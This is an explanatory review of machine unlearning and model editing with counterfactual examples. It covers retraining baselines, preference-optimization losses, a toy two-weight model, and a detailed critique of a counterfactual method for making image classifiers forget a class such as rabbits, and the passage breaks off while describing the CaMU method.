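# Counterfactual data for machine unlearning and model editing

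## What a counterfactual example is and how it can isolate one feature

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data, features or facts. Model editing is a related technique that changes one fact or behavior of a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Early work on unlearning grew largely out of European data protection law, which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. Deleting a record from a database does not change a model that has already trained on it. Researchers now also try to remove copyrighted books, outdated facts, features behind biased decisions, and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

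A neural network doesn't store each thing it learns in a separate place. Weights that help classify a rabbit also help classify a squirrel. Researchers call this overlap between the unwanted concept and the concepts they want to keep "entanglement". When removing the unwanted concept also removes knowledge they meant to keep, they call the loss "collateral damage".

A counterfactual example is a copy of an input with only the feature of interest changed, such as a loan application with a different gender recorded for the applicant. Because the rest of the input is the same, any difference between the model's two outputs comes from that feature, and an engineer can train the model to remove that difference.

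### What there is to remove

*A Survey of Machine Unlearning* (2022) sorts removal requests by whether they concern single items, features, classes, whole tasks or a stream of requests over time. For language models and image generators, requests can also concern concepts and facts. A single item might be one customer's record. A class is everything with one label, such as every rabbit in a set of animal photographs. A feature, such as gender in a table of loan applicants, appears in every row, so it isn't confined to any subset of rows. A concept, such as a painter's style, has more instances than anyone can list. A fact links two things, and *The Tokens Remember* (2026), a paper on editing and unlearning in language models, writes it as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). In this notation, an edit replaces o with a new object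 o′, while unlearning suppresses o without replacing it.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes using "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and keeping "unlearning" for removing the concept they represent. Suppose the forget set, meaning the examples whose influence should be removed, holds two circles and a star, and the remaining data hold many circles but few stars. A model trained only on the remaining data will still recognize circles. This is a success if the request was to delete those three records, but a failure if it was to remove the concept of a circle.

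### The retrained model and the usual measures

The standard of correct forgetting is the retrained model, a model trained from scratch on the retain set, which is everything outside the forget set. Training involves chance (random starting weights, random order of examples), so the formal definition compares probabilities. Write D for the training data, F for the forget set, A for the training procedure and U for the model that comes out of unlearning. Unlearning succeeds to within ε and δ if, for every set R of possible models,

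Pr(U ∈ R) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D without F) ∈ R) + δ,

and the same holds with the two models swapped. With ε and δ at zero, nobody could tell from the weights which route had produced the model.

For a concept, Triantafillou and colleagues replace F in the standard with all training examples that show the concept, but they concede that specifying that set may be impossible in practice. The set is no easier to specify for a fact, because one would have to find every sentence in the training text that states or implies it. For the largest language models, applying the standard costs too much anyway.

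Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word "unlearning" should apply only where the retrained model is the target. They would file training on replacement answers under knowledge editing, because it overwrites an output and leaves the influence of the old data in place. That is a fair objection to several methods that go by the name, though the broad usage is probably too settled to reverse. The practical part of their advice matters more: check whether a result includes a comparison with a retrained model, or only shows that the old answer has gone. (They also call the retrained model "counterfactual", since it is the model that would have existed without the data.)

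Most papers report retain accuracy and forget accuracy, the shares of correct answers on the retain set and the forget set. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both on two tasks. In the first, an image classifier had to forget 5,000 randomly chosen training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the second, it had to forget one person out of ten in a set of face photographs. One baseline was gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set.

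| Task | Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Accuracy on new images* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | Original | 98.29% | 98.34% | 80.80% |
| Random images | Retrained | 98.61% | 81.24% | 80.61% |
| Random images | Gradient ascent | 97.50% | 96.32% | 79.54% |
| One person | Original | 100.00% | 99.74% | 87.67% |
| One person | Retrained | 99.94% | 0.00% | 82.67% |
| One person | Gradient ascent | 88.09% | 0.80% | 76.67% |

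*For the second task, new images of the nine people the model should still recognize.

The retrained model still classifies 81% of the forgotten random images correctly, about the same as for images it never saw, because it can learn what a frog or a ship looks like from the remaining photographs. A method that drove forget accuracy to zero here would therefore be 81 points below the retrained model. Gradient ascent erred in the other direction and forgot almost nothing. On the second task, where forget accuracy should be zero, gradient ascent came close but lost twelve points of retain accuracy. The retrained model's accuracy on new faces also dropped, from 87.67% to 82.67%, but this is the result of a single retraining run, and another run could give a different figure.

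Membership inference tests whether an attacker can tell from a model's outputs that a given example was in the training data. After good unlearning, the attacker should be unable to tell forgotten examples from ones the model never saw. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a strong attack scored 0.749 against Li and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10. That was the best result among the unlearning methods they compared, but still worse than retraining. The test suits the deletion of records, but Triantafillou and colleagues point out that it suits concepts badly, because an attack can fail on every example in the forget set while the model still recognizes the concept from other examples.

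Many evaluations of unlearning in language models count how rarely the model reproduces the true answer, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. TOFU, a widely used benchmark of questions about invented authors, includes a retrained model for comparison, but Yoon and colleagues note that several later papers used the benchmark without that comparison.

### Changed inputs, changed answers, changed representations

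Researchers use "counterfactual" for a changed input, a changed answer and a changed internal state of the model. They want each change to be meaning-preserving, that is, to alter only the targeted feature, but the requirements for this differ a good deal among the three.

The most literal kind of counterfactual example is a changed input. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs of inputs that differ only in one attribute that should not matter. The pairs show the same digit in two colors, the same bird against two backgrounds, or, for a hair color classification task, the same portrait with the gender swapped. The number of pairs is often under 3% of the size of the training set. The paper measures how much a model relies on the attribute by the share of pairs in which the predicted class differs between the two inputs. A change preserves meaning only if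 everything that bears on the correct answer stays the same. If the software that swaps the gender also lightens the hair, the pair no longer isolates gender.

An older usage of "counterfactual" comes from work on explaining automated decisions. For example, an applicant who is denied a bank loan may want to know what would have to be different for the loan to be approved. *Towards Bridging the Gaps* (Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the standard formulation, which is to find the input x closest to the applicant's data x₀ for which the model's decision is favorable. *Debiasing Machine Unlearning with Counterfactual Examples* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from this sense when it makes a classifier that is meant to forget rabbits label them as similar animals. In this usage, the model's weights determine which features change, and nobody chooses them in advance.

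A counterfactual answer keeps the question and replaces the true answer with a plausible false one of the same kind, such as Rome for Paris, or an invented birthplace for a person the model should forget. Preserving meaning then requires that the false answer fit the question and that the model's other knowledge stay unchanged. The second condition is hard even to state, because facts imply other facts. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. An edit has to apply at least to paraphrases of the fact, and somebody has to decide which other related sentences it should affect.

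A counterfactual representation involves no new text or image. The engineer takes the model's internal activations, a long list of numbers z, and removes the part that encodes the unwanted feature. In the simplest case a single direction u of length one encodes it, and the new activations are

z′ = z − (u · z) u.

This preserves meaning only if nothing worth keeping lies along u, but entanglement means that something does. Triantafillou and colleagues also observe that even a successful method of this kind may guarantee only that a chosen family of classifiers, such as linear ones, can no longer detect the concept.

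### Gradient ascent and preference optimization

Ordinary training moves a model's weights θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss L, the measure of error. Gradient ascent reverses the step on the forget set F:

θ ← θ + η ∇L(θ; F),

where η is the step size. Practitioners often mix in ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage. The usual loss has no upper limit, so nothing in the procedure marks the point at which to stop. Nor does the engineer specify what the model should output instead. Triantafillou and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models put through gradient ascent, or a related method named negative preference optimization, did stop producing the target text. The probability had moved to paraphrases that carried the same knowledge.

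Preference optimization gives the model a destination. It trains the model to make one of two given outputs more likely relative to the other. The best-known version comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper about training language models on human preferences, and its usual abbreviation is DPO. For unlearning, the preferred output y₊ can be a counterfactual answer to the question x, and the rejected output y₋ is the true one. The loss for one such pair is

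L = −log σ( β · ( log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ) ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives output y for input x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model before unlearning. The constant β sets how closely the model should stay to the reference, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the formula. Suppose each output y has a reward r(x, y), and we want a model that earns high reward while staying close to π₀. The best such model, π, gives output y the probability π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π₀) + β log Z(x). In a common model of human choice, a person prefers y₊ to y₋ with probability σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)). The Z term depends only on the question, so it cancels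 in the subtraction, leaving the expression inside the loss.

At the start of training both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β = 1, if training makes the false answer four times as likely as before and the true answer a quarter as likely, the loss falls to log(17/16), about 0.06, and the gradient shrinks too. Gradient ascent doesn't weaken in this way. However, the DPO loss depends only on how the false answer's likelihood changes relative to the true answer's. It would fall just as far if the true answer became sixteen times less likely and the false one stayed the same, so a low DPO loss doesn't show that the model now gives the false answer.

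### A model with two weights

To see what a pair of inputs contributes, suppose a very small model scores each input as 2a + 3b, where a is a feature we want to keep and b is the one we want to remove. We want to change the weights from (2, 3) to (2, 0).

Suppose the engineer has only the input (1, 1), whose score is 5, and pushes that score to zero by the smallest possible change in the weights. The result is (−0.5, 0.5). Small gradient steps on that one score end up in the same place, because the gradient with respect to the weights is the input itself, (1, 1), and so every step takes the same amount from both. Feature a now counts against an input when it should count in favor, and b still has some weight. Judged by the score on the forgotten input alone, the edit looks perfect. (Gradient ascent proper would not even stop at zero.)

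Now add the counterfactual (1, 0) and require the two scores to be equal. Write w for the weights and d for the difference between the two inputs, here (0, 1). Equal scores mean that w · d = 0, and the smallest change that brings this about is

w′ = w − ( (w · d) / (d · d) ) d.

With w · d = 3 and d · d = 1, the new weights are (2, 0), as desired.

The edit is less precise if the counterfactual also changes a feature it should preserve. Suppose removing b also removes a fifth of a, so the counterfactual is (0.8, 0). Then d = (0.2, 1), w · d = 3.4 and d · d = 1.04, and the new weights are about (1.35, −0.27). The edit has removed about a third of the weight on a, which should have been kept, and left b with a small negative weight. Both inputs now score 1.08, so an engineer who checks the edit on the same pair will not see the error. In general, if the counterfactual is off by a small amount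 e in feature a, the edit removes about 3e from the weight on a, where 3 is the original weight on b. The same inaccuracy therefore does more damage when the model relied more heavily on the unwanted feature.

Using the closest input that changes the decision as the counterfactual works even worse in this setting. The nearest point to (1, 1) with a score of zero is about (0.23, −0.15), which changes both features. Requiring equal scores on these two points reduces the weights to (0, 0). A method that starts from such counterfactuals must also restrict what may change.

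Removing b's direct effect and matching a model retrained without b are different goals when a and b are correlated. If an analyst drops b from the data and refits the model by least squares, the weight on a becomes 2 + 3c, where c is the slope of b on a in the training data. The 3c term is the part of b's effect that shifts to a. If the features are uncorrelated, c is zero and the edit matches the retrained model.

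Training a model's outputs to be statistically independent of b doesn't require pairs, but *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) shows why it can't fully replace them. Independence describes a whole population, whereas a counterfactual describes what would happen to the same individual input if b changed, which ordinary data can't show. The paper does find that independence works well as a substitute in practice.

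Real collections contain many imperfect pairs. Suppose one copy of (1, 1) is (0.8, 0) and another is (1.2, 0). Requiring exactly equal scores within both pairs leaves only the weights (0, 0), because the two differences point in different directions and the model has only two weights. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by computing the covariance of all the differences, finding the few directions in which the pairs differ most, and removing those directions from a fixed set of features before fitting a classifier. In the example, the average squared difference is 0.04 along a and 1 along b, so removing the b direction from the weights gives (2, 0) again. The more common approach penalizes the squared difference between paired scores, which shrinks both weights. A penalty strong enough to cut the weight on b from 3 to 0.12 also cuts the weight on a from 2 to 1.

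Bai and colleagues prove that, with enough pairs, the error from estimating the directions shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs and grows with the noise in them. On two image collections with misleading colors or backgrounds, their method had higher mean accuracy than the penalty in 15 of 16 settings. The proof assumes that the errors in the pairs average out to zero, which automatic editing may not achieve. If the software lightens the hair every time it swaps the gender, the estimated direction will include hair color, and adding more pairs edited the same way won't correct it.

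Pairs can also fail when their edits miss relevant features. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) studied the reverse kind of pair, where a person edits a sentence just enough to change its correct label. A model trained on such pairs learns to rely on the edited features and tends to treat the rest as irrelevant. In the paper's linear analysis, edits that cover every relevant feature recover the right weights, but edits that cover only some can leave the model worse than no edits would. The same problem appeared when RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Training on pairs made by inserting words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3% but cut accuracy on negations from 69.3% to 55.0%.

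Counterfactual pairs can also miss cues when the aim is to make a model ignore a feature. Pairs that swap only "he" and "she", for example, don't address the gender cues in first names. Bai and colleagues tested combining pairs for different cues, using photographs of cars in which both the background and a nearby object were misleading. Using both kinds of pairs together gave higher accuracy on the worst-performing group of images than using either kind alone.

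## Making an image classifier forget rabbits by treating them as similar animals

CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, one of which is "rabbit". Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on the other 99 classes and then tested it on the rabbit photographs. It assigned 82% of them to just three classes: hamster (37%), mouse (26%) and squirrel (19%). Their unlearning method takes a classifier that can recognize rabbits and trains it to make the same mistakes.

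Doing this without retraining requires guessing which mistake the retrained model would make on each photograph. The guess is the class of the photograph's counterfactual, a version changed just enough that the original classifier no longer labels it a rabbit. Among these misclassified rabbits, the guess matched the retrained model's label 73% of the time. Assigning the three classes at random in the same proportions would have matched about 36% of the time, so the counterfactual carries information about the individual image.

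### Where a forgotten class ends up

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boundary Unlearning*, had already noticed that a model retrained without a class assigns most images of that class to particular other classes, near the edges where its predictions are least certain. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that models trained without automobiles tend to label them as trucks, and attributes this to similarities in the data because it happens regardless of the network's design. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) uses this pattern to build a membership inference attack that exposes privacy weaknesses in existing methods for forgetting a class.

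This approach requires a similar class among those the model keeps. *NOVO* (2025) tested a different unlearning method on a version of the collection with 20 broad classes. After unlearning, the model mostly classified aquatic mammals as fish, and large carnivores as large omnivores and herbivores. "People" had no similar class among those remaining, and the model classified them as invertebrates.

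### The causal model and the do-operator

Chen and colleagues analyze unlearning with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each class has a causal factor Z, such as the features that make a rabbit look like a rabbit. Related classes share a parent concept U, which for rabbits, mice and squirrels is "rodents", although rabbits are not rodents. A variable B, the domain an image comes from, affects both the animal and the background V. The image results from Z, V and some features of the related animals.

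Deleting data can bias the model in two ways. If most of the remaining rabbits sit on grass, the model may start to use grass as a clue, which Chen and colleagues call shortcut bias. If most of the deleted images are of squirrels, the model may favor the more numerous mice and rabbits, which they call label bias. They call both data-level bias because both come from choosing unevenly what to delete.

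Algorithm-level bias comes from the unlearning procedure. Training a model to label rabbits as eagles pushes it to rely on features that the two share, which can make it worse at classifying rodents and other birds. Labeling rabbits as mice should do less harm, because the model only has to stop using the features that distinguish one small mammal from another.

The remedy for data-level bias is the do-operator, a notation for interventions. P(Ŷ | Z) is the probability of a prediction Ŷ among images where the animal happens to be Z, with whatever backgrounds usually accompany it. P(Ŷ | do(Z)) is the probability if somebody set the animal to Z and left the backgrounds at their general frequencies. Leaving out the other variables, the two are

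P(Ŷ | Z) = Σ_v P(v | Z) · P(Ŷ | Z, v)

P(Ŷ | do(Z)) = Σ_v P(v) · P(Ŷ | Z, v).

Suppose nine in ten remaining rabbits sit on grass, while only half of all photographs show grass. The model gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.95 for a rabbit on grass and 0.55 for one elsewhere. The first formula then gives 0.91 and the second gives 0.75. The difference of 0.16 is the part of the first result that comes from the rabbit's usual surroundings.

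Summing over every possible background would take too long, so Chen and colleagues blend a single input. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each feature of the image, then treat the half of the features with the smallest gradients as background and the rest as the animal. They then add the average of some randomly drawn backgrounds, plus a fifth of the average of related animals, to the animal. Blending the inputs replaces an average of outputs with the output for an average input, which is exact for a linear model but only approximate for a neural network.

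If a model relies on grass to recognize rabbits, it will have large gradients on the grass, so the rule for finding the background will classify the grass as part of the rabbit. The correction may therefore fail where the shortcut is strongest.

### Making the counterfactuals

In the two-weight model, the nearest input that changed the decision also changed a feature worth keeping. Chen and colleagues try to prevent this by allowing changes only to the causal features Z. In practice they rely on two existing methods, one for images and one for tables.

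*Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the image method to explain how classifiers tell bird species apart. Late in the network, the classifier represents an image as a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each a list of numbers describing one region. To turn a rabbit into a hamster, the method can replace any of the rabbit's 49 cells with any of the 49 cells from a hamster photograph, which gives 2,401 possible swaps. It makes the swap that most raises the probability of "hamster" and repeats this until the classifier's prediction changes.

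Such a search may well replace a wing with a head. To discourage this, Vandenhende and colleagues use a second network to estimate whether two cells show the same body part, and they consider only the most similar tenth of the pairs. They also use several photographs of the target class. On 200 bird species, these changes cut the average number of swaps from 5.5 to 3.9 and raised the share of swaps between cells with the same annotated body part from 8% to 35%. That measure is strict, since many cells contain no annotated part, but 35% is still weak evidence that only the causal features change.

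The original method gives each class one target, the class that the classifier most often confuses with it. If all rabbits had shared a single target, at most 45% of the counterfactuals (the hamsters' share of the 82%) could have matched the retrained model's labels. The reported figure is 73%, so the target must have varied from image to image. This fits Chen and colleagues' description, in which the replacement regions come from several images under the same parent concept.

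For tables they use a method from Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*. It relies on a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses a record into a short code and another reconstructs the record from that code. The method searches for the smallest shift in the code that, once decoded, changes the classifier's decision. Protected features such as age stay fixed. Because the decoder has learned what real records look like, its output should be plausible. Pawelczyk and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old without a college degree whom a bank has refused credit. Cutting card debt from 5,000 to 3,500 and raising savings from 200 to 600 is a reasonable counterfactual, but raising monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 is not.

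The tabular datasets in the experiments have only two classes, such as good and bad credit risk, so a record can only be moved to the other class, whether or not the two are similar.

### The four loss terms

The training starts with two copies of the original model. One, the teacher, stays frozen, and the other, the student, changes so as to minimize

L = L_r + α L_f + β L_CB + γ L_CE.

Two of the terms protect the retained data. L_CE is the ordinary classification loss on retained images. L_r uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the student's output probabilities with the teacher's on the blended versions of those images. This divergence is zero when the probabilities agree and grows as they differ.

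L_f makes the student forget by using the same divergence to match its output for each rabbit image in the forget set to the teacher's output for that image's counterfactual. The counterfactual may lie just across the decision boundary, because the search stops as soon as the predicted class changes. If the teacher gives the counterfactual 48% for "hamster" and 45% for "rabbit", the student learns to keep "rabbit" as a close second for the original image, but forget accuracy would still count that image as fully forgotten.

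This target makes sense when the model must forget a whole class, but much less when it must forget only some rabbits. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) deleted half of the couches from CIFAR-100, and their retrained model still labeled 47% of the deleted images correctly. *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (2025), whose method also looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary, acknowledges that requiring misclassification departs from the standard definition of unlearning.

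L_CB is a contrastive loss, which means that it pulls some pairs of internal representations together and pushes others apart. Write ξ_j for the student's representation of a forgotten rabbit, ξ_cf for that of its counterfactual, and ξ_k for that of a retained image that the original model gives some other label. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

L_CB = −log( exp(ξ_j · ξ_cf / τ) / M ), where M = exp(ξ_j · ξ_cf / τ) + Σ_k exp(ξ_j · ξ_k / τ).

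The constant τ sets how strongly the most similar images dominate the sum. Minimizing the loss moves the rabbit's representation toward that of its counterfactual and away from those of the retained images. Chen and colleagues add this term because L_f only makes the outputs agree, and two images can get the same output while their representations remain far apart.

### Does the gradient argument protect the retained images?

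Chen and colleagues argue that the contrastive term barely touches the retained data. They compute its gradient with respect to the representation of a retained image, which up to the same constant is

( exp(ξ_j · ξ_k / τ) / M ) · ξ_j / τ.

Ordinary classification training tends to give images of different classes dissimilar representations. The product ξ_j · ξ_k should then be small, which should keep the gradient small and the retained image where it is.

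The formula is correct, but it includes real hamsters among the images to push a rabbit away from, even though the whole method depends on rabbits and hamsters being similar. Suppose the similarity divided by τ is 5 for the counterfactual, 4 for a real hamster and 0 for an airplane. The fractions in the formula are then about 0.27 for the hamster and 0.005 for the airplane, so the loss pushes the rabbit away from the hamster about 55 times as strongly as from the airplane. The loss therefore pulls the rabbit toward a hamster-like counterfactual while pushing it away from real hamsters.

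The argument also treats each representation as if it could move on its own. Training changes the weights, and all images share them. In a network with one layer, ξ = Wx, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the rabbit's own representation. This gradient can't be negligible, since it is what moves the rabbit. A training step of size η changes W by −η g x_jᵀ, which moves the representation of a retained image x_k by

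−η (x_j · x_k) g.

The retained image moves even if the loss has no gradient with respect to ξ_k, so the argument doesn't prove that the retained data is safe. It also doesn't cover L_f, which had three times the weight of the contrastive term in the ablation's full model.

Dolgova and Stich prove a related result for gradient ascent in linear regression. Compared with retraining, the extra error on a retained example grows, to leading order, with the square of its inner product with the forgotten example. They also study training on random labels combined with ordinary training on all the retained data. In their analysis, the ordinary training can correct the errors on the retained examples but still leave errors on new images that resemble the forgotten ones.

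The most informative test would therefore be accuracy on new photographs of hamsters, mice and squirrels. Chen and colleagues report averages over all the retained classes, which could hide damage to these three. If accuracy fell by 20 points on each of them and nowhere else, the average over 99 classes would fall by only 0.6 points.

### Forgetting whole classes

Chen and colleagues compare their method with five others. SCRUB comes from Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, and it also uses a student and a teacher. It pushes the student's outputs away from the teacher's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. Bad Teacher trains the student to imitate a randomly initialized network on the forget set. PUMA reweights the remaining data to make up for the deletion. SISA splits the training data among several models and retrains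 only those whose share contained deleted records. (CaMU, another causal method, is not in the comparison.)

The closest forerunner is the approach of *Boundary Unlearning*, listed in the comparison as Boundary Shift. It moves each forgotten image one large step in the direction that raises its loss, then trains the model to give the unaltered image the label that the original model gives the altered one. This is already a crude way to make the model label rabbits as the nearest wrong class. Boundary Shift trains only on the forgotten images, while the newer method also trains on the retained ones, so a difference between their scores may not come from better counterfactuals.

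The experiment removed either one or twenty randomly chosen classes and repeated this five times. These are the results for CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier:

| Method | Retain accuracy, 1 class removed | Forget accuracy, 1 class removed | Retain accuracy, 20 classes removed | Forget accuracy, 20 classes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 78.5% | 0.0% | 78.2% | 0.0% |
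| Bad Teacher | 75.5% | 4.2% | 72.3% | 6.9% |
| Boundary Shift | 76.5% | 3.2% | 75.2% | 6.1% |
| SISA | 76.1% | 0.0% | 76.1% | 5.6% |
| PUMA | 74.8% | 5.2% | 72.5% | 8.3% |
| SCRUB | 76.3% | 0.0% | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| Counterfactual method | 77.1% | 0.0% | 76.8% | 5.6% |

With twenty classes removed, the counterfactual method beats SCRUB by 1.9 points in retain accuracy and 0.7 points in forget accuracy. Chen and colleagues report these gains as 3% and 13%, which match only if they are relative differences rather than percentage points.

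Both retain accuracies also have a reported spread of 2.3 points. If these are standard deviations over five independent runs, the 1.9-point difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points and could easily be due to chance. However, the method's retain accuracy exceeds SCRUB's by 0.4 to 2.7 points in all eight settings, which cover two image collections, two network sizes and both numbers of classes, so a small advantage over SCRUB is plausible. SISA ties with the method on retain accuracy in one setting and has slightly better forget accuracy in another.

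SISA's results look wrong. A model trained without twenty classes has no examples from which to learn their labels, so its forget accuracy should be zero, as it is for the retrained model. SISA's reported figures are between 5.6% and 8.3%, so either the implementation didn't remove all the data or the measurement was wrong. Chen and colleagues also attribute SCRUB's weaker results to a random assignment of classes, but SCRUB doesn't assign classes and only increases the distance from the teacher's output.

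Even a forget accuracy of zero is weak evidence that the knowledge has gone. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested how easily models can recover a forgotten class, repeating the test for ten classes. After the *Boundary Unlearning* method, average accuracy on the forgotten class was 3.4%, and an existing relearning procedure raised it to 48%. After Bad Teacher, it rose from 3.4% to 86%. Yet in *RULER* (2026), a simplified version of Bad Teacher passed the tests based only on outputs. Neither study tested the counterfactual method, whose contrastive term might make recovery harder because it acts directly on the representations.

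### Random and uneven deletion

To test random deletion, Chen and colleagues removed 20% or 40% of the training data from the two image collections and from two tables, Adult (income) and German (credit risk). With 40% removed, they report retain accuracy 5% above SCRUB's and 8% above Bad Teacher's. A membership inference attack scored 0.07 against their method, 0.11 against SCRUB and 0.13 against Bad Teacher. They treat a lower score as better, but they define the score as the number of forgotten examples the attacker correctly identifies as forgotten, which would make a higher score better.

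They also report that their method runs 1.2 times as fast as Boundary Shift and 5.6 times as fast as SISA. This comparison probably leaves out the time needed to make the counterfactuals, which took Vandenhende and colleagues 1.15 seconds per image on a graphics processor, although their images were larger. At that rate, 40% of CIFAR-100 (20,000 images) would take more than six hours. Boundary Shift needs only one gradient step per image to find its new labels.

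The counterfactual method has its largest advantage when deletions are concentrated in one class. After 60% of the rabbit images were removed, SCRUB misclassified 72% of the retained rabbit images, and the counterfactual method misclassified 33%. Both methods train on the retained images, so this comparison is fairer than the one with Boundary Shift. But Chen and colleagues list only plain SCRUB, although Kurmanji and colleagues had built a variant for this situation. The variant saves the model after each round of training and returns to the version whose error on the forget set is about as high as on unseen images of the same kind. When Kurmanji and colleagues tested forgetting part of a class, with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a simple membership attack was right 78% of the time against plain SCRUB, 59% against the variant and 54% against a retrained model, where guessing would be right 50% of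 the time.

Losing a third of the rabbits meant to stay is also a lot of collateral damage. Dolgova and Stich address partial deletion more directly by training a small separate network on the retained images most similar to the forgotten ones, then using its output probabilities as the targets for forgetting. Because that network was trained on the remaining couches, it can still label a deleted couch as a couch. After half the couches were deleted, the edited model recognized 97% of the couches it was meant to keep, compared with 88% after training on random labels and 67% after gradient ascent. It recognized 53% of the deleted couches, close to the retrained model's 47%.

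For the two tables, Chen and colleagues assumed that 30% of the women asked for the deletion of their records. (The column for sex stays in the data, so this is a different task from removing sex as a feature.) They measured fairness by the rate of favorable predictions for women divided by the rate for men, where 1 means equal treatment:

| Method | Women-to-men ratio, Adult | Retain accuracy, Adult | Women-to-men ratio, German | Retain accuracy, German |
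|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, with bias correction | 0.89 | 76% | 0.91 | 68% |
| Boundary Shift | 0.77 | 74% | 0.84 | 63% |
| SCRUB | 0.76 | 72% | 0.82 | 65% |
| Counterfactual method | 0.85 | 74% | 0.89 | 65% |

The method improves fairness substantially and is no less accurate than these rivals. But the retrained model in this test included a correction for bias, so it is not the usual standard. The counterfactuals may also contribute little to the improvement. The method treats sex as part of the background V and averages over it, which could by itself make the predictions for women and men more alike.

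### Which part of the method does the work?

An ablation removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Chen and colleagues did this on CIFAR-100 after random deletion, always keeping L_r:

| Terms kept besides L_r | Retain accuracy, 10% deleted | Attack score, 10% deleted | Retain accuracy, 40% deleted | Attack score, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 90% | 0.02 | 79% | 0.09 |
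| Contrastive and classification | 79% | 0.04 | 67% | 0.15 |
| Alignment with the counterfactual (L_f) only | 80% | 0.09 | 70% | 0.17 |
| Contrastive only | 76% | 0.03 | 63% | 0.12 |
| Classification only | 73% | 0.15 | 61% | 0.24 |

The contrastive term alone gets a better attack score than the alignment term alone, which suggests that moving the representations matters more for forgetting than matching the outputs.

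The retain accuracies are harder to believe. The last row has no forgetting term, so the student just keeps training to classify the retained images and agree with the teacher on them. That should preserve accuracy better than anything else in the table, yet it gives the worst result, 17 points below the full method. Perhaps training on blended images does some harm that the counterfactuals offset, but the paper doesn't test this.

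The ablation also doesn't test replacing the counterfactuals with something simpler, such as the nearest wrong label or a random one, while keeping the rest of the method. *Boundary Unlearning* compared those two kinds of label on CIFAR-10. Training on the nearest wrong label left 5.9% accuracy on the forgotten training images, against 10.4% for random labels, and accuracy on new images of the other classes was 83.1% against 81.8%. Results from *CoUn* (2025), a later contrastive method, are consistent with this. Methods that manipulate labels scatter forgotten trucks across classes more widely than retraining does, while CoUn assigns more of them to similar classes such as automobiles. Choosing a similar class seems to help, but whether finding that class requires a full counterfactual image remains untested.

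## Image classifiers trained on noisy, adversarial or synthetic substitutes

The method for forgetting rabbits uses counterfactuals that still resemble the original photographs. Other researchers have trained classifiers on substitutes that look nothing like the forgotten images, and some of these classifiers match a retrained model just as closely on the usual measures. A substitute may therefore not need to preserve the original's meaning. Most of these studies can't establish whether it does, because they never vary the substitute while keeping the rest of the method fixed. An experiment with adversarial examples comes closest to isolating the substitute's effect.

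### A random image and a random label

In *CaMU*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use "counterfactual" very loosely. For each image the model should forget, their algorithm draws an unrelated image from the retained data and adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each pixel value. It then draws a random label from all but the forgotten image's true one. The counterfactual for a picture of a rabbit might be a grainy picture of a truck labeled "apple", so comparing it with the original isolates nothing about rabbits. Shen and colleagues reason that the noisy image should displace the model's internal representation of the rabbit, while the random label should disrupt the model's output.

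Training starts from a copy of the original model and alternates between two losses. Write x_f for the rabbit, x_r for the clean truck and x* for the noisy truck:

L₁ = KL(e(x_f), e(x*)) + KL(e(x_r), e₀(x_r))

L₂ = CE(x_f, apple) + CE(x_r, truck).

Here e is the representation in the model being trained, e₀ is the representation in the original model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. CE(x, y) is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to label y for image x.

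CaMU assigns the label "apple" to the rabbit, never to the noisy truck, so it is a form of random-label training with an extra loss term for the representations. The two losses also conflict if the truck is still recognizable under the noise, because L₁ then moves the rabbit's representation toward a truck's while L₂ trains the model to call the rabbit an apple.

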